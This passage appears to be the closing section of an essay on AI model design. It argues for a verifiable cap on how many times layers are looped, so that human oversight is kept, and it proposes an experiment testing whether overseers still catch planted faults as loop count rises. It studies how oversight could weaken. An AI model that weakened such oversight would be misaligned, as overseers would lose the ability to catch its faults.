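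On the present evidence, a cap seems the best of these choices for a company that can show a large saving. The cap should limit depth instead of loops and use a fixed reference, and an outsider should be able to check the figure. A company that can't show a large saving has no reason to accept even a small loss of oversight and should build Design A.

Better evidence wouldn't be hard to get. A developer could give pairs of small models the same data and later training, but run the layers once in one model and two, four or eight times in the other. If overseers catch the same share of planted faults in both, the critics should accept a higher cap. If that share drops sharply at four loops, the developer will know where to set the cap, at least for models of that size.
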